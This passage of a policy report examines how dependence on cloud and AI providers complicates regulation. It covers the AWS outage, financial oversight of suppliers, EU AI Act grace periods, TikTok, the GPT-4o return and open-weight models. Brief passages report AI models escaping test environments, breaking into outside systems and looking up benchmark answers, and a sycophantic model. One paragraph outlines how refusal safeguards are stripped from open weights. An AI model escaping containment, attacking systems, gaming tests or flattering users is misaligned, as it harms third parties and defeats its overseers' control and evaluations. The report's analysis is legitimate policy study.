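The outage of 20 October 2025 showed how much had come to depend on one provider. AWS uses automatic programs to maintain the list of network addresses that other systems use to find its DynamoDB database. According to Amazon, one of these programs ran late and replaced a new list for the company's northern Virginia data centres with an old one. Another program then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no addresses. The automatic system could not repair this, and engineers had to step in. Many other Amazon services rely on DynamoDB, including the system that starts new machines, and full recovery took about fifteen hours.

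The fault was in Virginia, but it disrupted Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website in Britain, along with Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and many other companies. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. Microsoft had a longer global outage from 12 to 14 November 2026, which Kirkwood reports affected government services, healthcare, schools and policing.

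An order to stop using AWS immediately would have begun much like the outage, except that the service would not have come back that evening. Regulators can therefore learn something from the outage about the disruption an order without notice would cause, but much less about the effects of an order that gives customers a year. The outage also shows that dependence can cause disruption even when no regulator is involved, which is why financial supervisors took an interest.

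### Financial supervisors and critical suppliers

Bank supervisors have long been able to tell banks to manage their suppliers better, but they had little direct power over the suppliers until the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) took effect in January 2025. On 18 November 2025, the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025)). The list also includes IBM, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

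One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each company. If the overseer suspects, for example, that a provider's main and backup data centres rely on the same fragile software, it can demand documents, question staff and inspect the provider's premises. If the provider refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The total can reach about half a percent of a year's turnover, far below the maximum fine under the Digital Markets Act.

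The overseer can then recommend, but not order, that the provider separate the two systems. The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer can make the refusal public, and national supervisors can require banks to take the risk into account. As a last resort, a national supervisor can order a bank to suspend its use of the service until the provider fixes the fault, or to end the contract.

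This last power resembles a withdrawal order, but it applies to the customer instead of the supplier. Before using it, the supervisor must consider whether the bank could keep operating without the service. It must also give the bank enough time to carry out its exit plan. So the harder a provider is to replace, the stronger the legal reason not to use this power, even if the fault is just as dangerous.

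DORA is meant to prevent that problem by making banks prepare to leave a provider. For any service that supports an important function, a bank must have a documented and tested exit plan, identify alternatives, and secure a transition period in its contract. Before signing, it must also consider whether it is becoming too dependent on one supplier. These duties should make a later suspension order less disruptive. But probably few banks have had to carry out a full exit from a major cloud, and a test on paper may miss the kind of problem Verint and Tursio found only when they tried other models.

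Parliament created a similar system in Britain in 2023, but the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers when AWS failed in October 2025, and the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury had found that more than 65 percent of British organisations rely on those four for their infrastructure (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The Treasury added five financial suppliers in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

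The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee these companies, but only for services that matter to the whole financial system. They can require a provider to test how it would cope with a severe failure, report incidents in stages, assess its own compliance and submit to a review by an outside expert (Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). They can also give the provider binding directions, which DORA's overseers cannot. In the worst case, they can forbid it to supply financial firms. Banks remain responsible for their own suppliers and must plan for both a sudden and an orderly exit.

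Supervisors do not appear to have forced any bank off a designated provider, or any designated provider out of the financial market. Both systems are very new, so it is too early to say whether oversight has made any cloud service safer. In late November 2026 the British regulators were still consulting on how to recover the cost of overseeing providers, with replies due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

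Even so, the design addresses one problem in Burnat and Davidson's model. Inspectors who can enter a building and demand records do not depend on what the provider chooses to disclose, or on customers having the energy to investigate. The benefits agency is not a financial firm, so it would gain little from this, though it might gain indirectly if a fix that supervisors obtained for the banks reached all of the provider's customers.

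### How late the rules came

Nobody can say exactly when cloud customers became locked in, but AWS had been on sale for about fourteen years when the European Commission proposed the first of these laws. Each law began to apply to the large providers several years after it was proposed.

| Rules | First proposed | Binding on large clouds | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act (switching) | February 2022 | September 2025 | 3.6 |
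| DORA (financial oversight) | September 2020 | November 2025 | 5.2 |
| UK critical third parties | July 2021 | July 2026 | 5 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | June 2027 | 6.5 |

The British date in the first column is when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said new powers were likely to be necessary. The CMA's competition work is not in the table because it has not yet produced a binding rule on cloud services.

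Dependence probably explains only part of the delay. The EU usually takes years to pass and apply a large law, and the Digital Markets Act was slow to reach AWS because its thresholds suited consumer platforms. The CMA preferred voluntary steps partly because it expected them to work sooner, and it was following a government instruction to support economic growth. But customers became more dependent during the delay. British spending on cloud services nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, so the rules now have to cover far more cloud use than if they had arrived on time.

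The rules that took effect most smoothly set a price or a date, or required a document to be published. A customer can see at once whether it has paid to take its data away, just as a computer maker knew when Microsoft was threatening it. Making services from different clouds work together has been much slower, as it was with Microsoft's server protocols. None of these rules depended on customers leaving. The Data Act's cap on charges protected everyone who stayed, and a bank can learn about an incident from its provider without moving anything. But the Data Act is also meant to make leaving a realistic threat, and there is still little evidence that it has.

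### The cloud beneath the models

Competing AI models often run on the same few clouds. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a market can therefore seem varied while everything in it depends on the same infrastructure. The AI search company Perplexity went offline during the AWS outage, although there was nothing wrong with its models.

This matters for a deployer that uses two models in case one fails. Suppose each model fails for 10 hours a year, each cloud also fails for 10 hours a year, and all the failures are independent. With one model, the benefits agency loses service for about 20 hours a year. Adding a second model on the same cloud cuts that to about 10 hours, because both models still stop whenever the cloud does. If the second model runs on a different cloud, the agency loses service for only about three minutes a year.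 Real failures are not fully independent, so the true figure would be higher, but a second cloud still protects against cloud outages in a way that a second model on the same cloud doesn't.

If a safety order withdrew the agency's main model because of the leak, the second model would keep working even if both ran on the same cloud. Switching to the second model might be easier on a shared cloud, since the agency could keep its contract, logins and some security approvals. Sharing a cloud is a serious weakness only if the cloud fails or the regulator acts against the cloud provider.

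AI may also change how much customers depend on their cloud providers. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of provider, though it expected AI's role to grow. By December 2026 the European Commission thought investment in AI was already increasing this dependence. But the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of moving between clouds.

Regulating a model can also require a cloud company's cooperation. When a deployer buys a model through AWS, Amazon runs the model on its own machines, and the developer cannot see the deployer's prompts. A regulator would need Amazon's cooperation, as well as the developer's, to trace who had used the leaking model or to make sure that every copy had stopped.

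## Whether widespread use makes governments lenient

Burnat and Davidson's model takes the penalty for harm as given, but in practice officials have to be willing to impose it. If they hold back because too many people depend on the product, that dependence obstructs regulation even where the law is clear and the product is easy to fix.

### What would count as evidence

Governments often delay or soften rules for reasons that have little to do with how many people use a product. They may worry about falling behind China, hope that AI will bring growth, listen to a well-connected company, or have honest doubts about the rule. A delay alone is therefore weak evidence that widespread use made a government lenient.

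Stronger evidence would be an official giving users' reliance as the reason for leniency, or treating a little-used product more harshly than a popular one with the same fault. If dependence is the cause, officials should also become more cautious about intervening as use grows, and most cautious about orders that interrupt a service.

Popularity can be mistaken for dependence. A benefits agency that cannot pay claimants without its AI model depends on that model. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day could watch videos elsewhere, but might still vote against a politician who banned the app. Both dependence and popularity can make politicians hesitate to regulate, but making it easier to switch would do little to reduce opposition from people who like the product.

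### Extra time under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives products already in use more time to comply than new ones. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit.

| Rules | New products | Products already in use |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 |
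| Machine-readable marks on AI output | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, private deployers | December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems, public authorities | December 2027 | August 2030 |

If the benefits agency were in the EU and had installed its claims system early enough, it would have until August 2030 to comply. A bank with an old credit-scoring system might never have to comply, as long as it didn't change the system's design.

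In the Act's preamble, the legislators said they wanted to avoid disrupting the market and to let people keep using existing high-risk systems. They thus openly accepted that reliance on a product can justify regulating it less strictly. However, EU product laws often exempt goods that are already on sale, and the legislators wrote this before most deployers had built much on AI. The two extra years for general-purpose models also matter less than they seem to, because models usually stay in service for sixteen months. A model that qualified would be retired by the end of 2026, well before its deadline.

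In June 2026 the EU postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the change, gives competitiveness, legal certainty and simpler rules as the reasons. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* adds the practical reason that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready.

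In July 2025 more than forty European firms, including Airbus and ASML, had lobbied for a two-year pause. Many of them were deployers, so this looks a bit like the organised resistance that Unruh described, but they complained mainly about unclear and overlapping rules and did not claim to be stuck with a provider.

Dependence explains little of the 2026 delay. We would expect a delay driven by fear of upsetting users to protect the most widely used products, and this one largely did not. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the EU's powers over general-purpose models, which hundreds of millions of people use. Legislators also shortened the proposed grace period for existing systems to mark their output, and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people.

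The delay may still cause dependence. The Commission's proposal moved the cut-off for existing systems along with the deadline, so a bank that installs a credit-scoring system in early 2027 could also be exempt from the rules until it significantly changes the system.

### The AI Office's first investigations

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

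Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026) reports that the Office asked how providers prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use. The Office left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, which could be a sensible way to save time or an early sign that it is too close to them.

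The Office then had to deal with two serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

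In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in English in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

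The Commission's decision to begin with these two providers suggests that it isn't afraid of popular ones. But users don't lose a service when OpenAI answers a letter or pays a fine. Dependence should matter most when the Commission considers a restriction or a recall, because users could then lose the service. So far the Commission has only talked about those measures.

If the Commission did drop the matter, it would also be hard to tell why. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing. The Office may also have too few staff. It was adding 38 when enforcement began, while a study that Lawfare cites recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. McNeil (2026) notes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that President Trump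 resents the EU's fines on American technology companies, and he would presumably resent a fine on a provider with few European customers too.

### TikTok

TikTok's case is harder to reconcile with the view that popularity does not protect a product. In April 2024 the US Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the video app's American business by 19 January 2025. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies that kept the app available would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

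TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, went offline on the evening of 18 January and returned about fourteen hours later, after Trump promised to delay the ban. When he took office on 20 January, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban for 75 days. He wrote in the order that he wanted to avoid abruptly shutting down a platform that millions of Americans used.

Trump extended the delay four more times, although the law allowed only one extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was already well advanced. Apple and Google could in theory have owed hundreds of billions of dollars in penalties. They kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 2025, when the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalized. ByteDance completed a deal on 22 January 2026, a year late, and kept just under 20 percent of a new joint venture that runs the American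 service.

Trump's order is very direct evidence, because in it the head of a government cited the number of users as a reason not to enforce a law. He had other motives, though. He credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, one of his party's biggest donors had a large stake in ByteDance, and the sale became part of his trade negotiations with China. Support for a ban had also fallen among American adults, from 50 percent in March 2023 to 32 percent in the summer of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center.

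Pressure from TikTok's users did not deter Congress either. In March 2024 the app urged users to call their representatives, and they flooded congressional offices with calls. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day. India had gone further in June 2020, when it abruptly banned TikTok after a deadly border clash with China, although the app had about 200 million Indian users.

The app's users probably explain a good part of Trump's reluctance, but more because they were voters than because they depended on it. The timing of the American law may also have mattered. The shutdown was nine months away and after an election when Congress voted, but by the time Trump took office the app had just stopped working on millions of phones. Legislators may likewise find it easy to vote for a safety rule with a distant deadline, and a regulator should not take the vote as proof that anyone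 will enforce the rule when the deadline arrives.

### The return of GPT-4o

User protests in August 2025 changed a provider's decision rather than a government's. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some compared the change to losing a friend. They protested online and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within about a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and did so within a week.

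The qualities these users missed in GPT-4o were close to the ones that worried safety researchers. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model after a few days because it flattered people and agreed with them too easily. Later in August, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits involving the model followed in November.

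OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said that by then only 0.1 percent of users were choosing the model each day. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its decision.

Users' attachment to the model almost entirely explains why OpenAI brought it back. Switching was very easy because GPT-5 was in the same app, so economists' usual measures of lock-in would not have captured the problem. The episode suggests that removing a model is easier if most users have time to gradually stop using it first, but anyone the model was harming would have kept using it for another six months.

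No regulator had ordered OpenAI to remove GPT-4o, so nobody knows whether one would have backed down. American officials grew more active as people's attachment to chatbots became obvious. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information about companion chatbots from OpenAI and six other companies. In October California passed a law requiring operators of such chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who mention suicide.

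On the same day, however, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill to protect children. He wrote that its broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using the products at all, and that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. The veto is some evidence that officials resist taking away a product people already use. But Newsom's objection is also a common one to badly drafted bills, and technology companies had lobbied against the bill.

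### Threats to leave

A provider can try to use its customers' dependence as bargaining power by threatening to leave. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, called this sort of argument blackmail, and within days Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The final Act included rules for general-purpose models. The most serious attempt to weaken those rules came from France, Germany and Italy, which proposed codes of conduct instead in November 2023. The French and German governments hoped to protect their countries' young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which few people depended on yet.

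Companies in other industries have carried out their threats, with mixed results. Facebook blocked news in Australia in February 2021 because of a bill that would have made it pay publishers. Within a week the government offered amendments that made it easier for Facebook to avoid the strictest terms, and Facebook restored the news. After Canada passed a similar law, Facebook's owner, Meta, began blocking news there in August 2023. The Canadian government refused to give way, even though the block stopped people from sharing news reports about wildfires that month. But it did reach a deal with Google, which had also threatened to remove news, under which Google would pay publishers about C$100 million a year.

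A clause in Britain's Online Safety Bill might have required messaging services to scan encrypted private messages, and WhatsApp and Signal said they would leave the country rather than do so. In September 2023 the government said that the regulator would order scanning only when it was technically feasible, but kept the power in the bill. Ministers did not want to be blamed for the loss of WhatsApp, but they also had no good answer to the engineers who told them that scanning would break the encryption. Doubts about the rule would therefore explain the compromise almost as well as fear of losing WhatsApp.

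Withholding a new feature is a weak threat because nobody has built anything on it yet. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay its AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission did not relax the Act, and in March 2025 it gave Apple detailed orders on opening its devices to competitors' products. Apple brought most of the delayed features to European iPhones in April 2025.

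The more a country depends on a provider, the more both lose if the provider leaves. Suppose a provider makes €500 million a year in a country and a new safety rule would cost it €50 million. If it left, it would give up ten times what it saved. Threatening to leave makes commercial sense only if the provider expects other countries to copy the rule or the government to give way first. Australia's government partly gave way, whereas Italy got the changes it wanted from OpenAI.

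### A government guarantee for OpenAI

A company can also become so important to the economy that a government will not let it fail. At a conference on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the borrowing that pays for AI chips, meaning taxpayers would cover the loans if OpenAI could not. OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. Friar withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

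David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. This applies the third view about switching to bankruptcy. It is a good argument as far as deployers are concerned, but less reassuring for the banks and chipmakers expecting payment from OpenAI.

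The episode counts slightly against the idea that governments already regard AI companies as too big to fail. But a government can easily rule out a rescue when nobody needs one. A rescue would also not necessarily make a government lenient about safety, since the government could attach conditions. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80 percent in the company.

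A government with money in a provider risks losing some of it by regulating. If it had guaranteed $20 billion of a provider's loans, a withdrawal order that bankrupted the provider could leave taxpayers to repay them. Easier switching would increase this risk, because customers would leave faster. The US government already owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, so a similar financial tie to a model provider is plausible.

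### Britain and the price of losing access

The popularity of Anthropic's newest models evidently did not stop the US government from restricting them in June 2026. British ministers asked the White House for an exemption and learned that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) reports a parliamentary committee's warning that Britain's partners could cut off its access at any time.

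The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, then asked the business department to urgently estimate what losing access to frontier models would cost the country. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026) summarises the *Financial Times* report of the request. Officials were to work out what British firms would lose if they went without a new model for even a few weeks while foreign competitors used it. They were also to consider whether foreigners with the newest models could find weaknesses in British systems before anyone in Britain fixed them.

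The request shows that dependence can worry a government at the highest level. The government was worrying about what Washington might do, not deciding whether to regulate Anthropic, so the request doesn't show leniency. The ministers' later statements were fairly tough. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control. The law firm TLT (2026) had already noted that the new government was saying it might regulate if voluntary measures fell short.

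But these were still only promises. The Labour Party had already promised, in its 2024 manifesto, binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government was slow to act well before the June shock, so hopes for investment and a wish to stay close to Washington explain the delay better than fear of losing access. The October announcement also expanded the government's own use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in its computer systems, after two pilots had helped find and fix more than a thousand. Narayan had told a UK Parliament committee that settling for less than frontier AI, in defence for example, would seriously compromise security. A government that believes this will find it harder to order such a model's withdrawal, even if it has promised legislation.

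Britain might also have to bargain for access. A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. These guarantees would protect hospitals and banks better than a contract the US government can override. But the United States could ask for something in return, and lighter rules for American providers would be an obvious request.

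Ministers could easily misuse the estimate. Suppose officials calculate that losing every American frontier model would cost Britain £2 billion a month. A safety order against one provider's model would cost much less if its customers could move to the others, just as the benefits agency's net loss was far below its $700,000 switching cost. A provider fighting the order would quote the £2 billion, and a minister who had not asked for the cost of losing that one model would be unable to rebut it.

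## How open-weight models change the problem

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, for download. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model. In 2026, British officials feared that the US government could cut their country off from American AI models, but it could not have cut off a model already stored on a British server. A deployer can run an open-weight model itself or rent access from a host, a company that runs models other firms may have developed. Verint chose an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to replace Claude 3 Haiku.

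The developer of a closed model controls who can use it. Once the weights are public, a regulator can more easily act against a company because deployers can get the same model elsewhere. Restricting the model itself becomes harder, though, because no company controls every copy.

### Why supporters think open weights help

Suppose the benefits agency rents an open-weight model from a host, and the regulator discovers that the host stores claimants' records carelessly. The agency could move to another host of the same model and keep its prompts and its tuned version. If the move cost $80,000 in tests and paperwork, instead of the $700,000 it would cost to change models, the regulator could ban the host from the market without much harm to the agency.

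The agency could also keep its own copy, which would still work if the developer went bankrupt, retired the model or quarrelled with the government. It could use the open model to bargain with a closed provider, although in Tsoy's model having such an alternative lowers the provider's fee but doesn't change how much the provider spends on safety.

Open weights also help people look for faults. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to audit and modify a model among the reasons for adopting an open one. If the agency's model were open, a university could test it on a million oddly worded claim forms without asking permission. The agency could then hire an engineer to fix the leak instead of waiting for the developer.

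### Why critics think they make control impossible

Critics reply that publishing weights is irreversible. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at that point but thinks governments can still apply controls elsewhere. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the model drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could correct its own service but not the copies other people had downloaded.

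People can also remove a model's safeguards. When a model refuses a request, a pattern appears in its internal calculations. Someone with the weights can find this pattern by comparing the model's calculations on harmful and harmless requests, then edit the weights to suppress it. The model stops refusing but keeps most of its abilities. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the download site Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

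Closed models have weak safeguards too, as the jailbreaks of Fable 5 showed. But the provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and improve the safeguards for every user.

Regulators can still order most users of an open-weight model to act, so the critics' remaining argument, that nobody is left to receive an order, is only partly true. Suppose 500 organisations use a model that leaks data, and 450 of them rent it from eight hosts while 50 run their own copies. The regulator would have to send 58 orders instead of one to a single provider, and would first have to find the 50. Organisations such as benefits agencies and banks can be found and generally obey the law, but a criminal who runs a private copy to break into computers would be hard to find and would not obey. Open weights are therefore a much bigger obstacle to rules against deliberate misuse than to rules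 against accidents.

### How much buyers use open models

Supporters' arguments that open models help customers bargain with providers or leave them would matter little if nobody used open models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80 percent of tokens and over 95 percent of revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, although they cost about six times as much as open models on average. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight, so the gap depends on how one averages the prices.

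When released, open models scored about 90 percent as well as closed ones on benchmarks, and they typically caught up within 13 weeks. Nagle and Yue calculated that if users switched from closed models to open ones wherever an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks, average prices would fall by about 70 percent and average scores would rise by about 14 percent. Users could also have gotten some of that saving by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

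This is hard to reconcile with the switching costs assumed for the benefits agency. If the agency paid $1 million a year for a closed model and an equally good open one cost a sixth as much, switching would save it about $833,000 a year. The first year's saving alone would be worth $794,000 today, more than the $700,000 cost of moving. Buyers who stay with closed models must face higher switching costs than the agency, value something the benchmarks don't measure, or be unaware of the open alternative.

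Nagle and Yue list explanations of all three kinds but cannot separate their effects. For instance, some buyers want an established company they can sue, and some wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors. A buyer's reason for using a closed model matters to a regulator because an order to leave it would put little burden on a buyer who just hadn't noticed the alternative.

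Use of open models has since grown quickly. The table combines Nagle and Yue's figure, a snapshot of OpenRouter by the investor Tunguz, and data from a gateway run by the software company Vercel. The gateway data come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and a later edition of it, and from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

| Service | Period | Open-weight share of tokens |
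|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 20% |
| OpenRouter | 2026 snapshot | 69% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% |
| Vercel | 22 August 2026 | 62% |

The August figure is for a single record day, and over the preceding two months the share was about half. Spending has moved less than tokens. Vercel reports that open models took nearly 9 percent of spending on the gateway in July, which implies that a token from a closed model still cost about six times as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, gained most in consumer work such as personal assistants. Such work is probably easier to move than a benefits system. Constellation Research reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open model in production in June.

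*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) tracks the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter. Their share of tokens fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July, but their weekly use nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. As with the leading models that Zhang and colleagues tracked, a provider can lose most of its share while keeping its existing customers.

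Some customers do leave their provider. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. This is good evidence that a firm can switch when the savings are large enough, though a single case is weak evidence of how many others could.

According to Taboga, customers who stay do so because they are buying a service, and the weights are only one part of it. The service also includes the software that feeds the model instructions and checks its output, connections to other programs, enough chips to answer promptly, and a contract with someone who is liable if things go wrong. Moonshot itself had to stop taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity.

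The best open models are also not always cheap. In Taboga's comparison, a standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on Kimi K3 and $3,443 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the open model was 29 percent cheaper. An open alternative therefore gives a deployer that needs a near-frontier model less bargaining power than average prices suggest.

### One model on many hosts

The $80,000 cost of moving between hosts was based on the assumption that the agency would get the same model from each. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with data from the last three months of 2025. They work for AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests among hosts, so they benefit if customers think the choice of host matters.

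Of the 29 hosts in the sample, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Hosts tended to list a model at close to the developer's own price, but they differed much more in speed, the longest text they would accept and how they reported errors. For example, one host might accept 50 pages of a claim while another accepts 200, or a host might return an empty message when something goes wrong, so the agency's software doesn't try again.

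Deployers can also benefit from these differences. By choosing among hosts, a user of Qwen3-32B could have cut costs by 37.8 percent compared with buying directly from the developer, and a user of DeepSeek-V3.2 could have got answers nearly twice as fast.

Li and colleagues did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good. A host can store a model's weights less precisely to save money, or add its own filters, and either could change how the model handles an unusual claim form. A regulator who has tested a model on one host therefore can't be sure that it is safe on another. The agency would need to repeat at least its most important tests after changing hosts, though it would probably have far less to rewrite than if it changed models.

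They also found that people kept using old versions after better ones came out. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, still had substantial use after Alibaba had released newer Qwen models. Developers of closed models typically switch them off after sixteen months, which forces deployers to practise moving to new models and eventually removes old faults. Nobody can force a deployer with its own copy to move. The agency could run the leaking model for ten years, and its staff might forget how to replace it.

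### How openness can build dependence

In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) includes the letter, but the results of the paper's own economic model are less reassuring.

The analysis covers two periods. In the first, an established developer sets its fee and chooses how open to be, from providing good documentation to releasing downloadable weights. A deployer then adapts the model to its needs and learns more about it through use. In the second, a new developer offers a competing model, and the deployer either stays with the first developer or switches.

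Openness makes an established developer's model cheaper to adapt, which encourages deployers to use it. It also makes leaving easier, because a deployer can reuse some of the published tools and settings with a rival's model. But leaving is harder once the deployer's staff have learned the model's quirks, because little of that knowledge applies to another family of models.

A simplified example shows how these forces combine. Suppose that full openness would save the benefits agency $40,000 when it adapted the rival's model, that half as much openness would save half as much, and that the two models are otherwise equally expensive. The agency stays if its experience with the familiar model saves it more than openness saves it on the rival. Xu and colleagues' three strategies for the developer then look like this:

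| Strategy | Saving from experience | Openness | Fee | Agency's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | $5,000 | Full | High | Leaves |
| Defend | $20,000 | Just under half | High | Stays |
| Dominate | $30,000 | Just under three quarters | Low | Stays |

When the agency has little experience with the model to keep it from leaving, the developer does best to encourage use now, charge a high fee and let the agency leave. When the agency has more experience, the developer can keep it as a customer by withholding information. If experience builds up strongly enough, the developer cuts its fee so that the agency uses the model more and learns more about it. The developer can then be more open and still keep the agency as a customer.

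A law requiring full openness can backfire in this third case. The agency would save $40,000 by using the rival's model but only $30,000 from its experience with the developer's model, so it would switch. The developer would foresee this and raise its early fee, since it would have no reason to keep it low. The agency would then adapt the model less in the first period. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if this early loss is greater than the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if deployers can take their experience with them when they switch.

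The economic model includes no accidents or safety regulator, so the trap it describes is an economic loss, not a safety failure. It is relevant to safety rules because it shows that a deployer can depend on a family of AI models because of what its own staff know, even when the developer has published a great deal. Changing hosts does not reduce that dependence.

A developer can also stop releasing the weights of its new models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then offered Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own services. Deployers that had built on Llama could keep their copies, but they could not run the newer model themselves. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on longer-term gains. If those gains do not come,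 more developers may close their new models.

### Relying on Chinese developers

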